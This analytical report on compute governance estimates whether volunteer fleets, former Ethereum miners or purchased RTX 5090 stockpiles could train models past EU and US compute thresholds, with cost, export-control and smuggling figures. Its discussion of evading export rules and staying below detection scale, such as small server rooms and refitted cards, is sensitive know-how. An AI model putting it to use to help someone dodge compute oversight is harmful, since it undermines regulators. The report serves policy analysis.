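About half of Folding@home's published speed comes from the unit it is reported in. According to the project's *FLOPS* page, that unit is "x86 FLOPS", an estimate of how many operations an ordinary processor would need for the same calculation. A graphics card computes an exponential in one of its own (native) operations, but the conversion counts it as 20, and it counts a square root as 15. Training consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, which count as one operation in both systems, so the native figure is the better guide to training speed. A participant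 in TomJohnson's *New Stats Update 4/8/20* (2020), a thread on the project's forum, pointed out that the published speed on 8 April, 2.36 × 10^18 x86 operations per second, corresponded to 1.18 × 10^18 native operations per second.

The project's method of counting devices inflated the speed further. Its public statistics included every device that had returned work within the previous 50 days (Shilov, 2020, *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*). By that count it had about 436,000 graphics cards in late March (table in Guru3D, *Folding@home Passes 1.5 ExaFLOPS in compute performance*), but they were never all on at once. The scientific paper *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) counted only devices that took part within a three-day window. It found about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor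 cores, and assumed a low speed for each.

| Count | Speed, FLOP/s | Total in 100 days, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-day count, x86-equivalent (Epoch AI) | 2.43 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 50-day count, native | 1.18 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Three-day count, x86-equivalent (Zimmerman and colleagues) | 1.01 × 10^18 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Three-day count, native | 5.3 × 10^17 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

*The last row multiplies the paper's device counts by its native speeds, 1.672 TFLOP/s per graphics card and 0.0127 per processor core.*

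Even the last row assumes that the machines would train as efficiently as they simulated. Folding@home's machines contact its servers only at the start and end of each piece of work, which takes between tens of minutes and a few days. In Pluralis-8B, a contributor's card had to exchange data more than once per second, and the fleet reached only about 21% of its rated speed. At 21% of the native speed in the last row, a 100-day run would total about 10^24 FLOP. However, Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed slow cards. A GTX 980 from 2014 is three times as fast as their average. If the real cards matched it, the total would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than a third of the EU threshold.

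Protein simulations also differ from AI training in precision, because they mostly use 32-bit numbers. Recent gaming cards train quickly because they have circuits that multiply matrices of 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which many cards in use in 2020 lacked. Several forum participants list cards such as the GTX 1070 and GTX 1080 Ti, which lack these circuits and have only 8 or 11 GB of memory.

### How long the peak lasted

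The published speed stayed above 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for about two months. Around 1 June, participants in the forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!* (2020) reported 2.19 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which they described as a drop of about 15%. That puts the peak at almost 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Later posts in the thread report 1.99 × 10^18 and then 1.71 × 10^18, and by early July the speed was below 1.6 × 10^18.

A 100-day run starting in early April would therefore have averaged about 2 × 10^18 by the published count, only about a fifth below Epoch AI's figure. If the run starts at the right time, how briefly the peak lasted matters less than the choice of unit. But a 50-day count is slow to reflect departures. The number of users who had completed work in the past week fell from 180,000 in late March to 100,000 around 1 June. One participant observed that the amount of finished work had hardly changed over the previous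 month, so many of those who left had probably contributed little.

The participants suggested summer heat, the first electricity bills and fading interest as reasons for the decline. By October 2025 the project had fallen to 1.3 × 10^16 native FLOP/s, about 1% of its level in April 2020. At that speed, 10^23 operations would take about 90 days.

### What a similar fleet could do now

The number of cards is more useful than their speed in 2020. If 280,000 volunteers each had an RTX 5090 running at the home rate, they would perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, just above the California and New York thresholds. But most gamers own much cheaper cards, and Pluralis required 24 GB of memory. If one volunteer in ten had a suitable card, that would leave 28,000, roughly the number needed to reach the EU threshold.

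Some of the 280,000 cards were not in homes either. Later in the thread *Over 2 exaflops!*, participants traced one of the largest contributors to perhaps 10,000 machines that appeared to be in Amazon's cloud. Later that summer, the number of Nvidia cards in the statistics rose from 220,000 to 423,000 within two weeks. The added cards were all on computers running Linux, which suggests that a company had connected a data center.

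Recruiting would also be harder for a language model than for pandemic research. Pluralis-8B received applications from 612 clients, about one-fortieth of the 26,000 cards needed for the EU threshold. However, its cap of 60 contributors and its technical requirements may have discouraged people from applying.

### How many cards mined Ethereum

Ethereum miners ran their cards for pay rather than for a good cause. The cards tried huge numbers of random inputs to a hash function until one gave a result below a target, and the miner who found it received newly created coins (ether). The function uses no floating-point arithmetic, so mining speed cannot be converted into FLOP, but the number of cards can be estimated.

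Ethereum's miners together computed about 900 trillion hashes per second in the summer of 2022, as estimated from the difficulty setting recorded in the blockchain. *Green NFTs* (2022), a study of the emissions from digital art sold on Ethereum, uses AMD's RX 590 as a representative mining card, with 27.3 million hashes per second at 163 W. The speeds and power draws below for the two Nvidia cards are typical of cards that miners had adjusted to save electricity.

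| If every miner had used | Million hashes per second | Power per card | Number of cards | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 590 (2018) | 27.3 | 163 W | 33 million | 5.4 GW |
| RTX 3070 (2020) | 60 | 120 W | 15 million | 1.8 GW |
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 120 | 290 W | 7.5 million | 2.2 GW |

The real fleet was mixed, and specialized machines did some of the mining, so this method can only narrow the estimate to 7 to 30 million cards and 2 to 5 GW. Even 7 million cards is more than 25 times the 263,000 needed for 10^26 FLOP.

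*GPT@home*, a blog post by Gensyn, a company building a paid network for AI training, gives different figures of about 70 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity per year at the peak and "several million GPUs". These two figures are hard to reconcile because 70 TWh per year is an average of 8 GW, which would be 1,600 W for each of five million cards, ten times what an RX 590 draws. Either the fleet was much larger or it used much less electricity.

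Few of these cards would have been suitable for training. Of the three in the table, only the RTX 3090 has the 24 GB of memory that Pluralis required. Miners also typically attached six or more cards to one cheap computer through low-bandwidth connections, since mining needs very little data transfer. Such a computer would not have enough main memory or internal bandwidth to feed six cards with training data.

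### What miners earned

Ethereum issued about 13,000 ether per day to miners, and in early September 2022, shortly before mining ended, one ether was worth about $1,600. Leaving out transaction fees, which added little by then, a card earned the following amount per million hashes per second (MH/s):

**13,000 × $1,600 ÷ 900 million MH/s ≈ $0.023 per day**

This comes to about $0.63 per day for an RX 590 and $2.80 for an RTX 3090. The RX 590 used 3.9 kWh per day, which would have cost $0.39 at 10 cents per kWh, leaving its owner about $0.24. Many miners kept mining anyway because they had already paid for the hardware.

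Miners had bought their hardware when mining paid much better. In May 2021, they took in about $2.4 billion with a network only two-thirds as fast. An RX 590 then earned about $3.50 per day and an RX 3090 about $15. At its average price of $650, an RX 590 would have paid for itself in just under seven months, after electricity costs. The rush to buy cards drove up prices, and *Green NFTs* reports that the price of an RX 590 rose from $450 to $850 after November 2020. An organizer who tried to attract tens of thousands of high-end cards quickly could expect a similar effect.

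### Electricity for a threshold-sized run

An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 W. Adding 175 W for the rest of the machine, including the processor, memory, fans and power supply losses, gives 750 W per card. The costs below assume 9 cents per kWh for industrial customers and 18 cents for households, which are close to American averages in 2026.

| Fleet | Cards | Power | Electricity in 100 days | Cost at industrial price | Cost at household price |
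|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, cluster rate | 6,000 | 4.5 MW | 11 GWh | $1.0 million | $1.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP, home rate | 26,000 | 20 MW | 47 GWh | $4.3 million | $8.5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP, cluster rate | 60,000 | 45 MW | 108 GWh | $9.7 million | $19 million |
| 10^26 FLOP, home rate | 263,000 | 197 MW | 473 GWh | $43 million | $85 million |

A cluster operator would normally pay the industrial price for electricity, and home users would pay the household price. At those prices, electricity for the EU run costs $1.0 million on a cluster and $8.5 million on home GPUs. The total is higher on home GPUs because the run needs 4.4 times as much card time and each kilowatt-hour costs twice as much.

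The home figures are probably too high, because a card that spends most of its time waiting for data draws less than its rated power. Owners can also lower the power limit, which usually slows the card only slightly. But European households often pay 30 cents or more per kWh, which would raise the bill for the EU run to at least $14 million.

A fleet three times as large that runs only eight hours a day uses at least as much electricity as one running all day, and may use far more. With the seven-hour catch-up phase of Pluralis-8B, the EU run would take about 600,000 cards and up to 360 GWh, costing $65 million at the household price. Shortening that phase, as Pluralis has since done, would therefore help such a fleet more than any discount on electricity.

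Drawing 750 W around the clock uses 18 kWh per day. An average American household uses about 29 kWh per day, so its consumption would rise by about 60%. Over 100 days, the owner would pay $324 for electricity, and the hardware would give off as much heat as a small electric heater all summer. The cost and heat are probably why Folding@home's volunteers left in June.

### What it would take to hold the cards for 100 days

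Volunteers would pay for their own electricity, which costs 13.5 cents per hour. An organizer who paid contributors would have to offer at least that much, and probably about as much as an owner could earn by renting out the card. At the home rate, the EU threshold takes 63 million card-hours.

| Payment per card-hour | Per card for 100 days | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.135 (electricity only) | $324 | $8.5 million | $85 million |
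| $0.25 (SaladCloud's lowest rent) | $600 | $16 million | $158 million |
| $0.35 (rent paid by Song and colleagues) | $840 | $22 million | $221 million |
| $0.50 (lowest rent at Lium) | $1,200 | $32 million | $316 million |

Owners receive less than customers pay in rent, because the marketplace keeps a share and the card is not always rented. An owner whose card is always rented at $0.25 earns at most $2.76 per day after electricity, in the same range as an RTX 3090 in the last weeks of Ethereum mining. Payments of $0.25 to $0.35 are therefore a plausible estimate for people who already own a card and would otherwise leave it idle. At those rates, the run to the EU threshold would cost $16–22 million.

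Renting cards in a cluster would cost less, about $9 million for the same run at HPC-AI's price, because each card does more than four times as much work there. Paying home users makes sense only if clusters are unavailable or the organizer has a reason to avoid them.

Payments at this level would also not persuade people to buy new cards. At Newegg's November 2026 price of $6,599, a card earning $0.35 per hour would take three and a half years to pay for itself after electricity costs. To match the RX 590's seven-month payback time in 2021, the organizer would have to pay about $1.40 per hour for each card, or almost $90 million for the EU run, and convince buyers that the payments would continue after the 100 days. Ethereum could attract millions of cards because its miners expected to earn for years.

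A network can also pay in its own currency, as the one behind Covenant-72B does. The organizer then needs less money, but someone still has to buy the coins from contributors who want to pay their electricity bills. Gensyn recommends giving early contributors especially large rewards and shrinking them once the network is big enough, but warns that such schemes can attract hardware for which there is no demand.

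Epoch AI uses Bitcoin as its upper reference point. It values the network's machines and infrastructure at about $30 billion, enough to build a data center that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can compute only hashes, so this figure indicates how much investment a currency can attract but is a poor guide to the supply of graphics cards.

### Servers, software and departures

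Folding@home's growth soon overwhelmed its servers. Forum participants say some volunteers' equipment sat idle because the servers could not hand out work fast enough. Folding@home thanks Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft, Oracle, VMware and others for helping to expand its servers, and several manufacturers for storage. AMD, Intel and ARM helped make the software run faster on their chips. A network that trained a model above a legal threshold might not get this help for free.

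A training project would also need to give its users more support than Folding@home does. Folding@home runs on almost any computer and can wait for slow ones. *A Performance/Cost Evaluation for a GPU-Based Drug Discovery Application on Volunteer Computing* describes a test in which a drug-screening job took 2.5 hours on the researchers' own hardware and up to 10.8 hours on volunteers' computers. Training tolerates such delays less well, and Pluralis had to ask home users to configure their routers.

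In Pluralis-8B, a contributor's card stayed for about three days on average. At that rate, a fleet of 26,000 cards would need almost 9,000 replacements per day, or six per minute. For a model of the size expected at the EU threshold, each new card would download up to 32 GB of parameters and optimizer data, which would take 21 minutes at 200 Mbit/s. Together, these downloads would require about 26 Gbit/s around the clock. Other cards could supply much of this data, but they would also need their upload capacity for training.

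The training text is a much smaller problem. At four bytes per token, 5.8 trillion tokens take up 23 TB, which the whole fleet could download over 100 days at an average of about 21 Mbit/s. The intermediate results that cards pass to one another are far larger. Even after Pluralis's 100-fold compression, a card in the middle of the pipeline sent and received about 27 megabits per sequence. At 80 sequences per minute, that is almost 12 TB per month. Some American internet plans charge extra above about 1.2 TB per month, so a contributor might have to pay for data as well as electricity.

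### Checking the work

Payment also gives people a reason to cheat. Some participants in SETI@home, a volunteer project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, faked results even though they could earn only points. In a paid network, contributors could collect money for training they never did.

A network can check contributors' work by giving the same task to two machines and comparing the answers, but honest results may not match exactly because, as Gensyn points out, different devices often compute the same operation slightly differently. Duplicating all the work would also double the fleet, to 52,000 cards for the EU threshold. Checking a random 5% would take only about 1,300 additional cards, and INTELLECT-2 and Covenant-72B both relied on samples of this kind. Whether sampling is enough depends on the penalty for getting caught. A contributor who can return under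 a new name loses little unless the network withholds part of the pay or requires a deposit.

Some wrong results come from honest contributors. Haque and Pande tested graphics cards on more than 20,000 Folding@home machines in 2010 and detected memory errors in two-thirds of them. Gaming cards generally lack the full error correction of data-center GPUs. Folding@home can resend a protein simulation that goes wrong, since the error affects only that piece of work, but when many cards train one model together, a bad update from one card becomes part of the model that all the others are training.

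## A stockpile bought by a state or company

A state or a large company would not need volunteers. It could buy the cards, install them in one building with a fast network and, in the best case, train at the cluster rate of 192 TFLOP/s per card. Reaching the EU threshold would then take 6,000 RTX 5090s instead of 26,000. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined such a purchase in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (May 2024). He focused on China because the United States restricts exports of data-center GPUs to Chinese buyers but largely exempts gaming cards.

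### The forecasts of 2024

The study simulates how many high-end gaming cards Chinese actors could collect by 2035 in three scenarios:

- **Baseline:** They import cards legally and stay below the level that would provoke stricter controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking worked and export policy for gaming cards stayed about the same.
- **Massive investment:** They spend heavily on legal imports and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considered this implausible, since Washington would react, and used it as an upper bound.
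- **Improved enforcement:** They have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some of the cards.

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. Data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. Even so, the stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to match the compute IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not be enough to keep up with the most advanced developers.

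The GPT-4 forecast agrees with the rates measured since. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4 at about 10^25 FLOP, and a more specific estimate is 2.1 × 10^25. At the Puro-2B cluster's rate per card, 100,000 RTX 5090s would perform that many operations in 13 days. This assumes that a fleet a thousand times larger would be just as efficient, but even at a tenth of the rate the run would take about four months.

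The GPT-5 forecast is harder to check. IAPS assumed that OpenAI's next major model would need far more compute than GPT-4, but the GPT-5 released in August 2025 reportedly used the same base model as GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute.

### What happened to speed and price

The threefold speed gap was about right for the H100. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, an H100 delivers 396 TFLOP/s, 2.8 times the 141 TFLOP/s estimated for 16-bit training on an RTX 5090 in a cluster. But by 2025 Nvidia was also selling the B200, which delivers about 900 TFLOP/s at the same utilization, more than six times as much as the RTX 5090. For buyers of the newest chips, the gap in 2025 was therefore already larger than the one forecast for 2035.

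The price advantage has also shrunk. In 2024, high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offered three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar. At its list price of $1,999, the RTX 5090 offered 3.2 times as much as an H100 at the mid-2025 price of around $30,000. At the November 2026 price of $6,599, an RTX 5090 costs $31 per TFLOP/s of 16-bit peak speed, about the same as the H100 at its 2025 price.

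Epoch AI cites Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs (the B200's) for data centers through October 2025. If all of them matched the H100 and B200, their combined rated speed would equal that of about 50 million RTX 5090s. A state or company trying to keep up with the frontier using a million gaming cards would have 2% of that speed.

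### Why China did not need the stockpile

No stockpile of the size IAPS described is publicly known. IAPS had given the main reasons one might never appear: Chinese companies could instead use domestic chips, smuggle data-center GPUs or rent computing power abroad.

Smuggling alone may have brought China as much computing power as 1.4 million RTX 5090s, measured by rated speed. According to Epoch AI, allegations of diverted or missing chips add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China had legally imported or produced itself. The true amount could be higher or lower, because courts have not confirmed most of the allegations and some smuggling has surely escaped notice.

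ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates China's computing power at about 2.7–2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting domestic, imported and smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. A second ChinaTalk article reached nearly the same figure, with more guesswork, by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI companies need to train and run their models. A million RTX 5090s would add about 8% to the total. That would be a modest gain for a country, but 1% of those cards could reach the EU threshold in about 60 days at the cluster rate.

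### Export rules for gaming cards

The American limit applies to each chip, however many a buyer combines. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of export controls, set it at a "total processing performance" of 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format, using whichever format gives the highest result. Sparsity does not count. Nvidia's specifications give:

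**RTX 4090: 660 × 8 bits ≈ 5,300**

**RTX 5090: 1,676 × 4 bits ≈ 6,700**

Both cards exceed the limit. Nvidia halves the RTX 4090's speed with 32-bit accumulation, which slows training on the card. This does not lower the card's score, because the score uses its speed with 16-bit accumulation, 660 trillion operations per second.

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship the RTX 4090 to China. Walton, a hardware journalist, wrote that officials would deny exceptions by default. Half a year later, IAPS read the rule less strictly, noting that gaming cards could qualify for a special exception at BIS's discretion because their makers do not design or market them for data centers. It concluded that Chinese buyers had partial legal access.

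Nvidia responded with slower versions for the Chinese market. The RTX 4090D falls just below the limit, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)*. The RTX 5090 D followed in January 2025. Nvidia rates it at 2,375 AI TOPS, which gives a score of 4,750. If its training speed fell in proportion to that rating, reaching the EU threshold would take 8,500 cards instead of 6,000. The RTX 5090 D V2 came out in August 2025 with 24 GB of memory instead of 32. A 289-billion-parameter model, the size expected at the EU threshold, would fill at least 193 of these cards, compared with 145 RTX 5090s.

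These rules slow down a Chinese buyer but do not stop it from reaching a training-compute threshold. They do not restrict companies in the United States or Europe that buy GPUs for their own use there.

### Refitted cards

Chinese workshops have partly overcome the small memory of gaming cards. In 2024, IAPS cited reports that they were replacing the cards' memory chips and rebuilding the cards to fit into servers. For GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters in Asia met repairers who salvaged components from dead boards of banned GPUs and modified them by hand.

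The best-known refitted card is an RTX 4090 with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount. The 289-billion-parameter model would need at least 97 of these cards per replica instead of 193, so the pipeline could be about half as long. The refit does not make the card compute faster, so the number of cards needed to reach a threshold falls only if shorter pipelines raise utilization. Refitting cards by hand can supply a laboratory more easily than a fleet of 60,000, and buyers lose the manufacturer's warranty.

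### What the cards would cost

RTX 5090 prices rose steeply in the second half of 2026. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) reported that price at the start of September. The card then disappeared from American online retailers, and third-party sellers asked up to $9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Tom's Hardware reported that 21 models were back at Newegg by 15 November, 11 of them sold and shipped by Newegg itself. The cheapest cost 30% more than the card had in early September.

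The table uses that price, $6,599. The other prices are round assumptions: $20,000 for an eight-card server without its cards, or $2,500 for a PC that holds one card; $600 per card for a fast network; and $200 per card for 100 days of internet service where the cards are in separate places.

| Fleet | Number of cards | Cards | Computers | Network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, cluster rate | 6,000 | $39.6 million | $15 million | $3.6 million | $58 million |
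| 10^25 FLOP, home rate | 26,000 | $172 million | $65 million | $5 million | $242 million |
| 10^26 FLOP, cluster rate | 60,000 | $396 million | $150 million | $36 million | $582 million |
| 10^26 FLOP, home rate | 263,000 | $1.7 billion | $658 million | $53 million | $2.4 billion |

*Purchase cost for a 100-day run on RTX 5090s, without buildings, staff or electricity.*

The cards account for about 70% of the total, so their price matters most. The first fleet would cost about $31 million at the list price and $76 million at $9,500 per card.

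A buyer free to choose would pick a single cluster, because spreading the cards over many sites makes the same run about four times as expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Robi Rahman, 2026) concludes that training runs on scattered hardware could exceed every existing threshold, which leaves a gap in enforcement, but that the extra cost currently makes such runs unattractive.

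### Renting data-center GPUs instead

The same raw compute is available from data-center GPUs. An H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs 1.42 × 10^18 useful operations per hour, so the EU threshold takes:

**10^25 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 7 million H100-hours**

For a 100-day run, that means about 2,900 H100s. Song and colleagues paid $2.90 per H100-hour for their reinforcement learning run, and at that price the 100-day run would cost $20 million. It would cost $28 million at $4.00 per hour, the public price that Luo and colleagues used for the H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100.

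| Way of obtaining the hardware | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Rent RTX 5090s in a cluster at $0.62 per hour | $9 million | $90 million |
| Rent H100s at $2.90 per hour | $20 million | $204 million |
| Buy RTX 5090s, servers and a network, and pay for electricity | $59 million | $592 million |

*Cost of one 100-day run. The RTX 5090 figures assume the cluster rate.*

The row for rented gaming cards shows the lowest cost but is the least realistic, because no rental company is known to offer 6,000 RTX 5090s on one fast network. If the cards ran at half the cluster rate, their rent would rise to $18 million, close to the cost of the H100s. The comparison also favors the gaming cards because their rate comes from mostly 8-bit training. If 8-bit arithmetic sped up the H100s by the factor of 1.36 that the Puro-2B team measured on its cards, the rent for the H100s would fall to $15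 million.

H100s also have practical advantages. The 289-billion-parameter model would need 145 RTX 5090s but would fit on 58 H100s, and developers have trained large models on thousands of such GPUs many times.

A buyer who used the gaming cards for a single run would have to recover about $39 million, two-thirds of the purchase price, to match the cost of renting H100s at $2.90 an hour. An owner who kept the hardware in use would break even at about the third run of this size, or within a year.

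That leaves open whether a long-term owner should buy gaming cards or H100s. At $30,000 each, 2,900 H100s cost about $88 million before servers, more than twice the price of 6,000 RTX 5090s. If the gaming cards ran at only half the cluster rate, however, the buyer would need 12,000 of them for $79 million, and the extra servers would use up the remaining savings.

### Who would still choose gaming cards

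Large companies avoided gaming cards even when they were a bargain, for legal and practical reasons, including Nvidia's license. Now that the cards are no longer a bargain, the most likely buyers are those who cannot get data-center GPUs.

Chinese developers fit that description better in late 2026 than they did a year earlier. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) reported on 16 November that BIS had issued an interim rule to stop Chinese firms from getting around the export limits by using AI servers remotely. A week earlier, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described a 51% non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's partners and a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s, a newer data-center GPU. Cards that comply with the export limits were also running short. Chinese demand for gaming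 cards may therefore outgrow supply, which would make domestic chips the more dependable source. IAPS had expected domestic chips to be about as fast as high-end gaming cards.

Some buyers have reasons unrelated to export controls. A university or small company may already own RTX 5090s for graphics, simulations or research, so training costs it little beyond electricity. Others may prefer owning a modest cluster to signing a cloud contract. These groups usually have tens or hundreds of cards, which is enough to reach 10^23 FLOP and perhaps 10^24, but not the EU threshold.

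### How visible a large purchase is

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers whether an international agreement on AI chips would have to include gaming cards. The agreement would rely on a security processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove or restrict what the chip computes. Aarne and Petrie expect that governments could exempt gaming cards if they made reasonable efforts to prevent stockpiling. Intelligence agencies and data center inspectors would quickly notice a state or major company using the cards on a large scale, and a buyer would stand out more as its share of the supply grew. If necessary, distributors could be asked to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers.

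Aarne and Petrie also argue, citing the IAPS study, that there are too few gaming cards for a stockpile to matter. IAPS thought a buyer could obtain hundreds of thousands or more. Both can be true if the aim is to control the most powerful models, as it is for Aarne and Petrie, because a stockpile would not keep up with those models. But the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP requires only 6,000 cards, a small part of even the lowest IAPS estimate, so scarcity alone cannot stop a buyer from reaching it.

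Sellers have begun checking their customers more closely. In October 2026, the American retail chain Micro Center started asking RTX 5090 buyers for identification and a declaration that they would not export the card (TweakTown, *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID*, 2026). The declaration follows government guidance against diversion, but federal law does not appear to require it. Nvidia reportedly shortened its list of authorized customers in Asia and sent inspectors to check whether their businesses were genuine (Morales, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, July 2026). IAPS recommended more of this scrutiny two years earlier, so the market has moved toward its improved-enforcement scenario.

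A criminal case from the same month suggests that these checks are far from complete. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced the indictment of a technology company's owner over GPU servers allegedly sent to China. Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*, reports that the GPUs named in the case include RTX 5090s and 4090s. At the November price, $300 million would buy about 45,000 RTX 5090s. If the charges are true, the authorities found a trade of this size only after most or all of the hardware had left the country.

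Export checks would also miss a company that bought cards and used them in its own country, because the purchase is legal. The cards would still be hard to hide. Six thousand cards fill 750 servers and draw 4.5 MW, and 60,000 draw 45 MW. The company would need suppliers for the building, the power connection and the network switches, and each would know about the project.

A smaller purchase attracts much less attention. At the same prices, 600 cards with servers and a network cost about $5.8 million, and a server room with 75 machines looks like many others. At the cluster rate, those cards would perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

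## DeepSeek-V3 and a proposed 10^24 limit: training below today's thresholds

A run does not have to reach 10^25 FLOP to produce a strong model. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

**6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

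DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model outperformed other open models and came close to the leading closed ones. Training took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. That is about 57 days on the company's 2,048 H800s. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken 11 times as many GPU-hours. By the same formula, Meta's run used about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold.

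### The same run on gaming cards

About 2,000 RTX 5090s at the cluster rate, or 8,700 at the home rate, could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in 100 days. The H800s that trained the model averaged about 327 TFLOP/s, a third of their 16-bit peak, so each did the work of only 1.7 RTX 5090s at the cluster rate.

The figure of 8,700 cards is optimistic because the home rate comes from a dense model whose layers fit easily on one card. According to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), DeepSeek-V3's weights alone take about 1,250 GB in 16-bit form, enough to fill 40 RTX 5090s. With gradients and optimizer data, one replica would need about 336 cards, so 8,700 cards would form only 26 replicas.

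The size of each layer is a bigger problem. Almost every layer has 11.5 billion parameters and contains 257 small sub-networks called experts. The layer's weights take 21 GB, and the weights and gradients alone exceed the memory of an RTX 5090. Several cards would therefore have to share each layer, and at each of these layers they would have to send every token's data to the cards that hold the experts it needs and back. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, each transfer would be about 470 megabits uncompressed and take more than two seconds at 200 Mbit/s. In Pluralis-8B, the cards exchanged compressed data, and only once every four to six layers.

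A fleet of home GPUs could more easily use the same compute to train a dense model with about 166 billion parameters, but that model would probably be weaker than DeepSeek-V3. Each replica of the dense model needs 83 GPUs.

### What a fixed amount of compute buys over time

Developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of capability, because their methods and training data improve. This is called algorithmic progress, and nobody has measured its speed well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three well-known estimates of the reduction, all of them a factor of about three to four per year.

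Newer estimates are much further apart. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. For each of several capability levels, MIRI identified the models that reached the level with less compute than any before them, and measured how quickly the required compute fell. The median rate was 16 times per year, and a weighted average was 60 times. The lowest estimate, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is about 1.6 times per year when the data and model size stay the same.

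Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess for the rate of 10 times per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The table applies four of these rates to DeepSeek-V3 over the two years from December 2024 to December 2026.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | FLOP for DeepSeek-V3's level after two years | RTX 5090s for 100 days, cluster rate | RTX 5090s for 100 days, home rate |
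|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Gundlach) | 1.3 × 10^24 | 770 | 3,400 |
| 3 (older estimates) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 220 | 960 |
| 10 (Epoch AI) | 3.3 × 10^22 | 20 | 86 |
| 60 (MIRI's highest) | 9 × 10^20 | 1 | 3 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with Puro-2B, which used 18 times as much compute in 2026 and performed like small models from 2024. This one run does not refute the estimate, because its developers were not trying to set an efficiency record. But the estimate's method has known weaknesses. Epoch AI notes that the lines it produces often rest on a handful of models, and that some imply absurd rates such as 30,000 times per year. Developers also tune newer models for benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

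Another dispute, over how much efficiency gains depend on scale, matters more for a compute limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save more compute in larger runs, so growing compute budgets may explain much of the progress that had been credited to new ideas. If so, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would improve more slowly than the historical average, and a fixed limit would stay effective for longer.

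The evidence for this is also thin, because the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It considers better data the more likely explanation, and developers of small models can use better data too.

### Strong models below 10^25 and 10^24

Epoch AI also combines benchmark results into a single capability score, which allows a more direct comparison.

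| Model | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | no estimate | 144.9 |
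| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | no estimate | 159.4 |

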